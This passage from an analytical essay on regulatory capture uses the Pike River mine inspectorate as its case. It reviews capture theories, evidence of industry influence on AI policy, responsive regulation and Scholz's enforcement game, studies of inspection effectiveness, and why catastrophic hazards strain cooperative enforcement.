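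The same outlook partly caused the shortage of inspectors. During the 1990s officials came to see safety as the mine operator's responsibility and concluded that the state could monitor mines less. A department that expects inspectors to drop in, look around and agree on improvements needs fewer of them than one that expects them to audit a mine's gas records. The government set the overall budget, but the department decided how much of it went to mines, so it is misleading to treat money and goals as separate causes.

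### Were the inspectors captured?

After the explosion the department hired Neil Gunningham, a lawyer and social scientist at the Australian National University, and David Neal, a senior barrister, to review its dealings with Pike River. According to the Pike River Royal Commission, they found it "striking" that the inspectors had only ever used negotiated agreements with the company. The reviewers acknowledged that this could raise a suspicion that the inspectors "had been captured", meaning they had become too sympathetic to the company's interests. They rejected the suspicion because the inspectors "never met resistance in any form".

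Under responsive regulation, persuasion is the correct response to a firm that never refuses to cooperate, so an inspector who relies on it need not have an improper motive. Gunningham and Neal also judged the inspectors' workload reasonable and two inspectors a fair allocation for such a small industry.

Their review, dated July 2011, criticised the lack of audits, codes of practice and training, and managers' ignorance of mining. The Otago Daily Times' *Mine deputies fired for breaches* reported that the review suggested there might have been grounds for prosecuting the company long before the explosion. But the reviewers worked from the department's files, without its health and safety investigations, and had no access to the mine's managers or to any document written after the explosion.

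The commission had all of these and came to the opposite view. It found that the company had resisted, even if it "expressed good intentions". The company had supplied information about the methane ignitions late and only after reminders, and had put off the second exit for two years. The commission also rejected the reviewers' conclusions about workload and resources.

The commission has the stronger argument on whether there was resistance. Gunningham and Neal could answer that Pike River's managers only delayed, since they did not order Poynter off the site or tell him that they would not build an exit. But if a firm agrees and then does nothing, the miners are no safer than if it had refused. The department had allowed for this in its own procedure, which required inspectors to move to a formal notice when a firm broke an agreement. Because Poynter and Firmin set no deadlines, the company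 could never clearly break an agreement.

It is still unclear whether the inspectors were captured. Captured inspectors ask for little, so they seldom meet resistance. The calm that Gunningham and Neal took as a sign that the inspectors were not captured would therefore also be expected if they were. The commission's finding doesn't prove capture either, because inspectors may overlook resistance for other reasons. They may be too busy to notice it, or their managers may have taught them to be patient.

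The commission found that the inspectors took Pike River for a "best practice" company without having the information to judge. A confident presentation and a series of polite meetings can produce that kind of trust, and the company may well have encouraged it. The commission did not find that the inspectors were captured, which would also require the industry's own influence to have caused their leniency.

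The history of the inspectorate offers only a little evidence of such influence. Some mining companies complained about the levies in the early 1990s, and in 1998 Parliament removed the requirement to collect them from coal mines, which later made it easier to leave the inspectorate small. But when officials first proposed moving the inspectors to the Department of Labour, the mines joined the inspectors in objecting and argued that safety would suffer. An industry that wanted weak oversight had little reason to object, although it may have preferred inspectors it knew. Poynter's next job was as a mining inspector in Queensland, rather than with a mining company, according to Barrett's *Qld inspector recalls being overworked in NZ*.

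Gunningham returned to the subject in *Lessons from Pike River* (2015), after the commission had reported. He now argued that a skilled and adequately resourced regulator is essential and that the law is likely to fail in practice without one, which puts much more weight on resources than the review had. He also blamed neoliberalism, the belief that markets work best when the state interferes little, for leaving safety regulation open to erosion. If he is right, ideas that suited mining companies could have weakened the inspectorate even though no company had asked for it.

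### The 2013 investigation

In November 2012 David Smol, the head of the ministry that had absorbed both departments, apologised to the families and promised an independent investigation. Scoop quoted him as saying he wanted to know what the commission's findings meant for him as an employer. David Shanks, a public servant, and Jane Meares, a lawyer, carried out the investigation. RNZ reported that they interviewed staff from the two former departments and studied the departments' procedures.

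The Pike River report concluded that officials' actions, or more often their inaction, could have contributed to the tragedy, but that no individual employee was at fault (International Coal News, *Pike River report finds no one accountable*). It said the Ministry of Economic Development had handled the company's mining permit "in a light-handed and perfunctory way" (Mining Weekly, *Pike River report assigns no blame*). Smol explained that the ministry's policy had been to process applications as fast as possible and that it had explicitly excluded safety from consideration. He accepted that the Department of Labour had not been firm enough with the company. RNZ's *Calls mount for Pike River prosecutions* (2013) reported that he also attributed the department's failures partly to the introduction of the 1992 Act, while others were calling for its former managers to be prosecuted.

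Shanks and Meares had to decide whether the ministry had grounds to act against any of its employees. An official who faithfully carries out a bad policy has not broken the terms of his job. Their result is therefore consistent with the department having the wrong goals, but also with the whole department having come to favour the industry.

To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know whether companies had lobbied the department's managers for gentler inspection, and whether the inspectors were softer on mines than their colleagues were on other dangerous workplaces. The department never compared its enforcement in underground coal mines with enforcement in other industries or countries. It could not easily check a single company's record either. Firmin told the commission that the database's summary of a firm's compliance history left out negotiated agreements, including those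 the firm had broken.

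## Regulatory capture and how to tell whether it has happened

It is hard to tell whether mining companies captured the New Zealand inspectors, partly because people use "capture" for several different processes. A company may keep officials quiet with the prospect of a job. An agency may gradually come to favour the industry because nobody else takes an interest in its work, or its inspectors may come to see a site as its managers do. Each process leaves different evidence, and a shared outlook may leave almost none.

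### From ageing agencies to a market for rules

In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised Charles Perkins, an American railroad president, not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railroads. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, but that the supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that the commission would lean further towards "the business and railroad view of things" as it aged.

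The political scientist Marver Bernstein quoted this letter in a 1955 book, which described a life cycle through which agencies can be captured without bribery. Pressure builds after some hardship or scandal until the legislature passes a law. The young agency is keen but inexperienced, and well-organised firms fight it in court. Then the public loses interest, the agency's political allies move on to other causes, and only the firms stay involved. The mature agency settles for avoiding conflict with them, and the old agency protects the industry's existing arrangements until another scandal restarts the cycle.

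The evidence for the cycle was thin. Carpenter and Moss (2014) point out in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that Olney's letter shows only what one interested observer expected the commission to do. New Zealand's mining inspectorate also fits the cycle poorly, because it visited mines much more often as an old specialist body than it did after the government moved it into the Department of Labour in 1998.

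In 1971 the economist George Stigler explained capture as a trade rather than as the result of an agency's ageing. The state can keep competitors out of a market or fix prices, and firms offer votes and money in return. If a rule costs each of ten million customers a dollar a year, opposing it isn't worth any one customer's time, but the five producers who share the ten million dollars have good reason to hire lobbyists. Stigler concluded that, as a rule, industry acquires regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". His examples included weight limits on trucks, which competed with railroads, and licences that restrict entry to an occupation.

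In Stigler's account, an industry wants more regulation because it keeps rivals out. Carpenter and Moss use the term "corrosive capture" for the reverse, in which firms get rules or enforcement weakened to save themselves money. If capture explains why a safety inspectorate rarely issues notices, it is corrosive capture.

Stigler also thought researchers should infer a regulation's true purpose from its effects. By that method, Pike River Coal's benefit from the delay to its second exit would count as evidence that the department meant to help the company. Carpenter and Moss cite the economist Roger Noll's objection that every regulation moves money from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners will find them.

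### Buying an agency's silence

In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole model regulation as an interaction among a legislature, an agency and a firm. The firm's costs are either high or low, and only the firm knows which. The legislature wants the service to continue, so it must set terms that a high-cost firm would accept. A low-cost firm can then claim to have high costs and keep the difference.

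The legislature employs the agency to find out whether the firm's costs are low. The agency sometimes finds proof that they are, and sometimes finds nothing. It cannot forge proof, but it can hide proof by reporting that it found nothing. The firm will pay the agency to do this, up to the amount that hiding the proof is worth to the firm.

Paying is expensive, however. The firm can't safely hand over cash, so it has to offer something like a consultancy or a later job, which costs the firm more than it is worth to the official. The legislature can therefore prevent the bargain without matching the firm's whole gain. It needs to set the agency's reward for reporting so that

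reward ≥ firm's gain from silence ÷ cost to the firm of a favour worth one dollar to the agency.

Suppose an official's silence is worth $600,000 to the firm, and each dollar's worth of favours to him costs the firm three dollars. The firm can offer him at most $200,000 worth of favours, so a reward of $200,000 for reporting is enough to match any offer. If the reward is only $150,000, the firm can offer him favours worth $160,000 at a cost of $480,000. The official is then $10,000 better off, and the firm $120,000 better off, than if he had reported.

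The legislature can also make favours harder to pass on, for example by requiring officials to wait before they join a firm they have regulated. If each dollar's worth of favours then costs the firm four dollars, a reward of $150,000 is enough. Or the legislature can make the official's silence worth less to the firm. Laffont and Tirole found that the legislature should do this by refunding more of the firm's actual costs and letting it keep less of any saving. The firm then gains less by hiding that its costs are low, but it also has less reason to become efficient.

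In Laffont and Tirole's model, an interest group has more power when it benefits from the legislature's ignorance, because the agency helps a group by withholding information from the legislature. In Stigler's model, by contrast, the group willing to pay the most gets its way.

In a safety inspectorate, the hidden fact would be a dangerous fault instead of a low cost, and an inspector's silence would save the firm the expense of a stoppage. Inspectors are seldom rewarded for reporting such a fault. At the Department of Labour, Kevin Poynter's superiors praised him for avoiding formal orders, so issuing a notice may have counted against him. A very small favour could therefore have bought his silence, but that does not show that anybody offered him one. An official with no reward for acting may fail to act without any bargain. An inspector also has to know about a fault before he can sell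 his silence, and Poynter had not read the mine's gas records.

### Influence without a bargain

Firms can influence a regulator without paying it. Carpenter and Moss mention models in which officials want to serve the public but firms deter them by threatening political or legal retaliation. *Regulatory capture and quality* (Tai, 2016) models capture as a change in what the regulator wants rather than as a trade, and the industry brings about this change by spending resources on it.

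Kwak (2014), a law professor, tries to explain in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* why American bank regulators so often adopted the banks' positions before the crisis of 2007–2009, apparently in good faith. He suggests that officials more readily accept a view from someone they regard as one of their own group, someone of higher status, or someone they know and will meet again. He calls the result cultural capture.

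Kwak drew much of his evidence from experiments. In one, researchers told players that some of them were "stars" because of their trivia quiz results, but had picked the stars more or less at random. Other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. In another, trainees in a Swiss army programme trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, although the platoons had been assigned at random. Kwak also describes a visit by staff of a new consumer protection agency to a large bank. An employee of the bank's regular regulator told an executive, "No, I'm one of you," after he mistook the employee for one of the visitors and introduced himself.

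Relationships may influence even an official who doesn't want a job in the industry. Kwak quotes Ayres and Braithwaite, who developed responsive regulation, as saying that the most mundane explanation of capture is that regulators "seek a conflict-free work life". An inspector will see the same mine manager again next month but may never meet the miners' families.

The experiments show that people respond to group and status even when it makes no sense, but not how much this matters to a trained inspector applying a statute. Kwak accepts that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided the outcome. Some of the regulators may simply have found the economic case for free markets convincing, as many economists did.

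An agency's dependence on firms for information is easier to observe. If an agency learns about a site mainly from its owner and cannot check what it hears, its decisions will follow the owner's account, however independent its staff feel. Poynter, for example, learned of most of Pike River's methane ignitions from outsiders. Firms can also supply too much information. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner, whom Kwak cites, calls it "information capture" when interest groups send an agency more technical material than it can process, knowing that it has to consider all of it.

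### The revolving door

The "revolving door" is the movement of staff between a regulator and the industry it regulates. Officials who come from the industry may bring its outlook with them, and those who hope to work there may go easy on a future employer. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) explains why the prospect of a job can work better than a bribe. A bribe needs an explicit agreement, which a whistleblower can reveal, but an official who has watched lenient colleagues move into good jobs needs no such agreement, so there is no incriminating document to find.

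Emery and Faccio's *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* traced the careers of 1.9 million people in top corporate positions and found that one in three public firms in the United States employed a former regulator. Firms tended to hire former regulators when regulation increased or when the firm received fines. Among firms more prone to cheating, fines became less frequent after the hire. This could be because the former officials had influence over their old colleagues, but also because they taught their new employers to obey the rules or to hide breaches better.

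Makkai and Braithwaite's *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (1992) tested the idea using data on Australian nursing home inspectors' attitudes, earlier jobs, ambitions and enforcement of the standards. In these data, capture took three distinct forms: identification with the industry, sympathy with the problems that homes had in meeting the standards, and a lack of toughness about enforcement. Because the forms were distinct, an inspector could sympathize with an overstretched home and still believe in punishing it.

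They also had different causes. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to have less tough attitudes. The hope of a future job in the industry predicted identification and sympathy, but past jobs did not.

Makkai and Braithwaite found that neither the attitudes nor the career variables explained much about how tough an inspector's actual enforcement was. On this evidence, it would be rash to infer how Poynter would treat a mine from his career, or even from his opinions, although one might expect him to have softer attitudes because he had managed three mines.

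Makkai and Braithwaite did find that tougher inspectors were more likely to leave the agency over time. An inspectorate can therefore become softer without any inspector changing his mind, and a survey of those who remain would not reveal why. They concluded that capture depends more on the situation than on the inspector's character, and that banning moves between regulator and industry is a flawed policy. They studied Australian nursing homes, where inspectors can see many of the faults for themselves. Inspectors' attitudes might matter more in a mine or a chemical plant, where they rely more on what managers tell them, but the nursing home data cannot show whether this is so.

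### What would count as proof

Carpenter and Moss thought that scholars and journalists diagnosed capture far too easily, and they set a three-part standard. The accuser must first say what the public interest required, specifically enough for others to dispute it. He must then show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest. Finally, he must show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. They write that a motive is not enough. If a father and son quarrel days before somebody murders the father, the police should take an interest in the son, but no court should convict him on the quarrel alone.

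The Department of Labour's record at Pike River meets the first requirement, because the regulations said that a mine needed suitable exits. It comes close to meeting the second, because the inspectors let hydro mining begin without them. There is very little evidence for the third. The company wanted to be left alone, but the inspectors were following departmental policy. A facilitative regulator can fail like this because of a theory its officials believe, a minister's instructions or a shortage of staff. The firms benefit in each case, even if they did nothing to cause the failure.

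American mine safety is a similar case. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Wallach's review of Carpenter and Moss's book, summarises a chapter on it by the political scientists Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer. Critics of the mine inspectorate see a captured agency that acts only after an accident. Gordon and Hafer argue that it responds to changes in the political climate, and that voters sometimes elect governments that favour business. Enforcement also rises after a disaster because the public is shocked. The rise in prohibition notices to New Zealand coal mines after the Pike River explosion fits that pattern. It is unclear, however, whether voters who choose a pro-business government have thereby accepted fewer inspections of coal mines.

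Wallach calls Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture "exceptionally demanding". He notes their concession, in a footnote, that even their best candidate, the board that once controlled which American airlines could fly where, does not clearly meet it. They also admit that requiring proof of intent may make them miss real cases. This is a serious weakness, because firms hold most of the evidence of intent. A company that influences officials through friendly conversation and occasional job offers can escape a finding of capture more easily than one that reveals its intent in a memo.

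Without a requirement of intent, any decision that suits an industry and looks bad in hindsight could count as capture, and the word would add nothing to the complaint that the decision was bad. Wallach thinks this is part of the term's appeal, since an accuser who calls an agency captured can avoid explaining why its policy harms the public. Richard Posner, the judge and legal scholar, suggested in the same book that it might be clearer to retire the term.

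The strict standard seems right for accusing a particular agency of capture but wrong for deciding what precautions to take. Courts do not need proof that any judge has favoured a relative before they bar judges from hearing relatives' cases. Similarly, a government can limit how much an inspectorate depends on a company for information before anyone has shown that a company exploited that dependence. When an agency has already failed, the cause of the failure matters more for repairing it than whether the failure counts as capture, because a rule about inspectors' later jobs will not help if they are following a minister's policy.

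Comparisons can narrow down the cause of lenient enforcement even without written evidence. If enforcement changes soon after an election, political direction is the more likely explanation. If it softens only towards firms that have hired the agency's former staff, industry influence is more likely. If inspectors issue many more orders once they have time to read the files, the agency was probably understaffed. Researchers can rarely make such comparisons cleanly. An article in ProMarket lists two further obstacles: a lack of agreed measures of capture and of qualified auditors who could apply them without bias.

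### Evidence from AI policy

The most direct study of capture in AI policy, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), is now dated. It is based on 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, when the American AI safety institute was new. Most of the experts worked in American universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, and two were current or former congressional staff. None worked for a company that developed general-purpose models. The interviewer showed them a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which ones mattered in AI.

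| Channel of influence | What it involves | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Shaping which problems officials think about | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying and taking part in formal consultations | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers who advise officials | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what officials get to know | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Benefiting from officials' deference to prestigious people | 7 |
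| Media capture | Influencing press coverage | 7 |

The figures count the interviews in which experts identified a channel. They don't measure how well the channel worked. Showing people a list probably raised the numbers. Most of the experts did not think that American AI policy was already captured, though many were uneasy about the industry's influence. Most feared that capture would lead to weak regulation or none.

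Wei and colleagues used a looser definition of capture than Carpenter and Moss, requiring industry influence and a result against the public interest but not intent. The public interest was still hard to define, because the experts they interviewed named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but others mentioned innovation, competitiveness or legal certainty. A light rule may therefore look like good policy to someone who puts innovation first and like capture to someone who puts safety first.

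Newer evidence comes from what companies tell regulators in public. American agencies invite written comments on proposed rules and publish most of them. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, gathered 2,664 substantial comments on 40 AI proposals and requests for information, and used language models to extract the sources each comment cited. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society organisations cited significantly more research and law. This is the opposite of what we would expect if companies were overwhelming agencies with technical material. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone enable information capture.

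That is good evidence against one mechanism of capture in one setting. The researchers measured what commenters supplied, not what agencies did with it, and their data didn't cover private meetings. They also cite earlier research on federal rules in general, which found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, disproportionately influence the final text. If that holds for AI, companies may be getting their way without supplying much evidence.

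*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a paper from the Dublin AI accountability research group AIAL, lists 27 patterns of corporate capture and identifies 249 cases of them in 100 articles. The articles were published around the negotiation of the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025. The catalogue is useful for seeing how companies try to influence policy, but it can't show how often they succeed, because reporters cover the lobbying they notice and a case can fit a pattern without having changed a rule.

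### Safety rules as a barrier to rivals

Other writers fear that companies will welcome AI safety rules, as Stigler's theory predicts. Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, argues that AI safety regulation is especially vulnerable because powerful incumbents can exploit it for economic or political advantage. R Street, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, compares safety advocates to the Baptists in an old story about American alcohol laws. Baptists campaigned to close the bars on Sundays for moral reasons, and bootleggers quietly supported them because it was good for business. Likewise, safety advocates may be sincere while a large company steers their rules to its own benefit.

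A rule with a high fixed cost can favor large companies even if nobody planned it that way. A company with thousands of staff can afford a department to write safety reports, unlike a company with twenty. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, adds that rules often apply above a threshold meant to identify the most advanced models. Because the technology moves quickly, a threshold set today will later cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, concludes that legislators should mostly leave new technologies to the general law of contracts, fraud and negligence.

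Firms in other industries may have supported regulation because it kept out competitors. The tobacco company Philip Morris lobbied in the 2000s for the Food and Drug Administration to regulate tobacco, and Wallach finds it easy to believe that it wanted to keep out new competitors. The economist Kip Viscusi thought that large American textile firms stopped asking for changes to the limits on cotton dust once they had paid to comply, because the cost now kept newcomers away. Carpenter and Moss reply that the limits might have lasted because rules are hard to change or the public supported them. Cotton dust damages workers' lungs, so a limit on it could have been good policy even if it suited the biggest firms.

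The same caution applies to AI. A large developer's support for a licensing rule is a reason to look closely at who could meet its terms, but it doesn't show that the rule is unnecessary. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed mostly worried about rules that were too weak.

A large company could want both costly entry requirements for newcomers and gentle inspection for itself. But an AI safety institute that cannot block a release cannot keep a rival off the market, so it has little to offer a company that wants protection from competition, except perhaps the prestige of a government test. The company would benefit more from a mild report, or from silence about a bad result. In Laffont and Tirole's terms, the institute's staff would then need some reward for publishing what they find.

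## When cooperation with firms works, and when it fails

A firm may benefit from a good inspector as well as a captured one, because cooperation can save the firm money while reducing harm to the public. Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, describes a California manufacturer that was legally required to install a scrubber, a device that cleans exhaust gases. The manufacturer persuaded the local air pollution agency that switching to a thicker oil would cut emissions by more than the scrubber would. It saved millions of dollars, and the air was cleaner than if the agency had insisted on the scrubber.

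Rules cannot cover every danger in every plant, so an inspector who works through the rulebook may miss a plant's worst danger. Firms are also more willing to mention a new problem if they expect help with it. And an agency that spends less time on reliable firms has more time for the others.

But a flexible agency is easier to cheat. For example, the manufacturer might have exaggerated what the new oil would do. Scholz used game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, to work out when even a firm that cared only about money would choose not to cheat.

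### Scholz's enforcement game

Each year the firm either complies or evades, and the agency either enforces flexibly or insists on the letter of the law. Neither knows beforehand what the other will do. Scholz roughly estimated the figures for cooperation and for a legal battle from two California pollution cases, and invented the figures for the other two outcomes.

| | Agency is flexible | Agency is strict |
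|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | Firm pays $2 million; pollution falls by 100 tons | Firm pays $4 million; pollution falls by 125 tons |
| Firm evades | Firm pays $1 million; pollution falls by 50 tons | Firm pays $3 million; pollution falls by 75 tons |

If the firm and the agency meet only once, the firm saves $1 million by evading, whatever the agency does. The agency gains 25 tons by being strict, whatever the firm does. So the firm evades and the agency is strict, which leaves the firm with a bill of $3 million and the agency with a reduction of 75 tons. Both would have preferred a cost of $2 million and a reduction of 100 tons. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

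Evasion is less attractive when the agency and the firm deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose the agency plays tit-for-tat. It starts out flexible, turns strict the year after the firm evades, and becomes flexible again once the firm complies. A firm that evades once saves $1 million that year. To get back on good terms, it must comply during a strict year the next year, which costs $4 million instead of the $2 million it would have paid had it not evaded.

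Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the firm cares about next year. Scholz writes *w* for the present value of a dollar due in the next round, allowing for the chance that there will be no next round. Let *t* be the firm's payoff from evading a flexible agency, *r* from complying with a flexible agency, *p* from evading a strict one and *s* from complying with a strict one. These are −1, −2, −3 and −4 in the table. The firm does best by complying if

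*w* > the larger of (*t* − *r*)/(*r* − *s*) and (*p* − *s*)/(*t* − *p*).

The first fraction compares the gain from cheating with the cost of making up for it. The second ensures that a firm already fighting the agency would gain by giving in. Both equal one half here. An average industrial company at the time discounted the future by about 20 per cent a year, which Scholz converted to a *w* of 0.8. That is above both fractions, so the company would comply. The agency would get 100 tons instead of the 75 it would get under constant strictness, and the firm would save $1 million a year.

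The agency has to forgive as well as punish, because a firm blacklisted for good would have no reason to start complying. Flexibility also makes compliance more attractive. In another of Scholz's examples, a firm will cooperate only if *w* exceeds 0.67, but the threshold drops to 0.23 if flexible treatment cuts the firm's compliance costs by a tenth. Lower penalties for cooperative firms have a similar effect. In this model, raising everyone's fines by the same amount would not change the threshold, because only the differences between the payoffs matter.

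### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, also recommended tit-for-tat, but they doubted that firms care only about money. Braithwaite had interviewed executives and watched inspections in nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies. He often saw nursing home managers agree to expensive improvements even where the regulator never prosecuted anyone. Two owners of otherwise poor homes kept residents who could no longer pay, at a substantial loss. Other owners thought mainly about profit, and many people seemed moved by duty on one occasion and money on another.

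An inspector who begins with threats insults managers who meant to comply and may lose their goodwill, but if he never goes beyond persuasion, managers who don't intend to comply will exploit him. He often can't tell the two apart beforehand, so Ayres and Braithwaite have him start with persuasion and choose his next step based on how the firm responds. They cite an estimate by Chester Bowles, who worked in the American price-control agency during the Second World War. He thought that 20 per cent of firms would obey any rule, 5 per cent would try to evade it, and the other 75 per cent would obey if the agency convincingly threatened to punish the 5 per cent. This was an experienced official's guess, but it explains how penalties for a few firms might support voluntary compliance by the rest.

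The pyramid also addresses a weakness of bargaining, which is that firms can gain by delaying. A firm that haggles over a fault puts off the cost of repairing it and may win a concession, even if it eventually complies. If each refusal brings a heavier penalty and more frequent inspections, delay stops being profitable. If a firm is too stubborn or badly run to respond to penalties, the regulator can still shut it down.

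Ayres and Braithwaite argue that the more severe a regulator's harshest measures are, the more cases it can settle with its mildest ones. They call such a regulator a "benign big gun". An earlier study of 96 Australian agencies found a group that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them, including the central bank, which could take over other banks. However, the study could not measure whether these agencies achieved their aims.

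Friendly inspectors also learn things that hostile ones do not. Braithwaite often saw a mine's safety director or a head nurse take an inspector aside, describe a danger that head office would not pay to remove, and ask him to demand a fix. This works only if head office thinks the inspector can enforce the demand. Informants have less reason to come forward if the agency never punishes anyone. A facilitative regulator may therefore lose this information, which is one of the main advantages of being friendly.

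### When the conditions fail

The case for tit-for-tat holds only if the regulator finds out when a firm cheats, is ready to escalate, will deal with the same firm again, and can survive being deceived once.

Slow detection weakens the threat. Scholz models this as longer rounds. If the agency needs two years to discover evasion, a firm with an annual *w* of 0.8 values the next round at only 0.64. If discovery takes four years, the figure falls to about 0.41, below the threshold of one half in the pollution example, so the firm does better by cheating. Cooperation can also slow detection. Many American workplace inspectors told researchers that a firm had duped them after they began inspecting it more casually because of its good record. Heavy workloads can slow it too. The federal workplace safety agency, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), had one inspector for every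 1,515 sites, while the food and drug regulator's food division had one for every 77.

A regulator may also detect cheating and not escalate. In the pollution example, strictness gains the agency 25 tons. Scholz supposes that leniency brings it political support that it values as much as 26 tons. The agency is then better off being flexible every year, whatever the firm does, and the firm is better off evading every year. He calls this combination the equivalent of capture. The praise Kevin Poynter received from his superiors could have had the same effect without any pressure from industry. Campaigners can also destroy cooperation. If they attack every compromise as corrupt, the agency may become strict with everyone, and firms lose their reason to cooperate.

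Some regulators lack serious penalties and have to bluff. British water pollution inspectors in the 1980s could threaten only trivial fines, so they talked about the humiliation of appearing in court. Ayres and Braithwaite doubted that such a bluff would last long in a more litigious country like the United States.

Repeated dealings matter because a firm gains nothing from a good reputation with an inspector it will never meet again. The same is true of a firm that may not exist next year. Scholz notes that companies close to bankruptcy care little about future rewards, so their *w* is low. By that reasoning, even if its managers were polite, Pike River Coal was a poor candidate for patient persuasion because it was running short of cash.

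Long relationships also carry risks. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that the conditions that foster cooperation, such as frequent contact and wide discretion, also foster capture and corruption. Rotating inspectors would reduce the danger but break up useful relationships. They instead proposed tripartism, which gives a third party, such as a trade union or public interest group, a place in the negotiations between regulator and firm. In *Responsive regulation*, a later summary of his work, Braithwaite still treats this as essential, arguing that without it money will capture and corrupt regulation. New Zealand's mine inspectors had adopted persuasion without tripartism, and dealt mainly with managers.

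### Evidence on inspections and penalties

The best-known test of workplace inspections comes from California, where the safety agency randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries to inspect between 1996 and 2006. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine (2012) described to a congressional subcommittee how he, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson used this random selection to compare 409 inspected firms with 409 similar firms in the same industries and regions. They counted injuries from insurance claims rather than firms' injury logs, because inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs, which can make safety seem to get worse.

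After an inspection, firms had 9.4 per cent fewer injuries than the comparison group, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent. The improvement seemed to last at least five years. Inspections showed no sign of harming sales, jobs or wages. By 2006, 4.4 per cent of the inspected firms had gone out of business, against 5.6 per cent of the comparison group, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

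The study was not quite a randomised trial, because the researchers did not have the list from which the agency had drawn its firms and had to choose the comparison firms themselves. The US Department of Labor reviewed the study and therefore rated its evidence of cause and effect as moderate. It also thought the two groups were well matched, since their injury trends had been similar before the inspections.

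These results support sending inspectors but do not show what inspectors should do when they arrive. Levine acknowledges that a firm might improve because it had to correct a violation, because the inspector told it something useful, or because the visit made managers think about safety. The first explanation supports enforcement, while the second would equally support a purely advisory service.

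*A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety regulatory enforcement* (Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues, 2016) searched 11,947 citations and kept 43 studies. It found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries, and moderate to limited evidence that inspections without penalties have no effect.

A larger fall in injuries after inspections with penalties than after those without would suggest that advice alone is not enough, but it could have other causes, because inspectors do not penalize firms at random. A firm that escapes a penalty may have had little wrong with it, and so little to improve. A firm inspected after a run of accidents will often have fewer the next year anyway, because unusually bad years tend not to repeat. *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries*, a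 2013 Cochrane review by Mischke and colleagues, concluded that inspections reduce injuries in the long term but not the short term, that the effect of fines is uncertain, and that the evidence is of low or very low quality.

Newer reviews have strengthened the case for inspection more than for any particular style of inspection. Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues (2022) combined 100 studies in *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* and found that enforcement works fairly consistently, though its effects are smaller than those of engineering changes that remove a hazard. Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues (2026) pooled earlier and recent studies in *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health and safety* and found that inspected workplaces had a 25 per cent lower risk of injuries than uninspected ones (95 per cent confidence interval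 3 to 43 per cent). Inspected workplaces also had a 32 per cent lower risk of breaking safety rules, but that estimate was just compatible with no effect.

Cooperative programmes are also hard to judge when they admit only firms with good results. OSHA runs a voluntary scheme for firms with good safety systems, and its members have far fewer injuries than their industries' averages. But Levine points out that firms need a below-average injury rate to join and stay. If 100 ordinary firms adopted the scheme's methods and the methods did nothing, some would still have below-average injury rates two years later by luck. Only those firms could join, so the scheme would appear to have made its members safer.

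None of this evidence tests tit-for-tat directly. A direct test would compare regulators that escalate after a refusal with regulators that keep persuading. Braithwaite cites later studies that he believes show responsive regulation is effective, including more than a hundred working papers from a tax research centre, many of them based on qualitative evaluations. On the present evidence, inspections prevent injuries and penalties probably help. It is plausible that persuasion works best when backed by penalties, but the support for this comes more from theory and fieldwork than from controlled comparisons.

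### Why catastrophic hazards are different

These studies measure injuries that happen often enough to count. A catastrophic hazard violates the fourth condition. An agency that plays tit-for-tat learns that a firm is cheating only after it has been cheated. In Scholz's example, the result is 50 tons of extra pollution in one year, and the agency can turn strict in the next. In a mine full of methane, the first deception may kill everyone underground before the inspector can turn strict.

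A regulator of catastrophic hazards can't wait for proof of bad faith before it stops dangerous work. It can be patient about a faulty form or a missing handrail, but when a fault could cause a disaster before the next inspection, the fault matters much more than the firm's attitude. For example, a mine without a second exit can trap miners even if its manager sincerely intends to build one.

The rarity of disasters also makes it hard to learn whether a regulator is any good. Suppose a plant has a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic accident each year under a bad regulator and a 0.1 per cent chance under a good one. If the years are independent, the probabilities of ten years without an accident are

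bad regulator: 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90 per cent;
good regulator: 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 99 per cent.

The bad regulator allows ten times the risk that the good one does, but it will probably have the same spotless record. If an observer starts out thinking that a regulator is equally likely to be good or bad, ten quiet years should raise their estimate that it is good to only about 52 per cent. It would take roughly 250 quiet years before they should think it ten times as likely to be good as bad.

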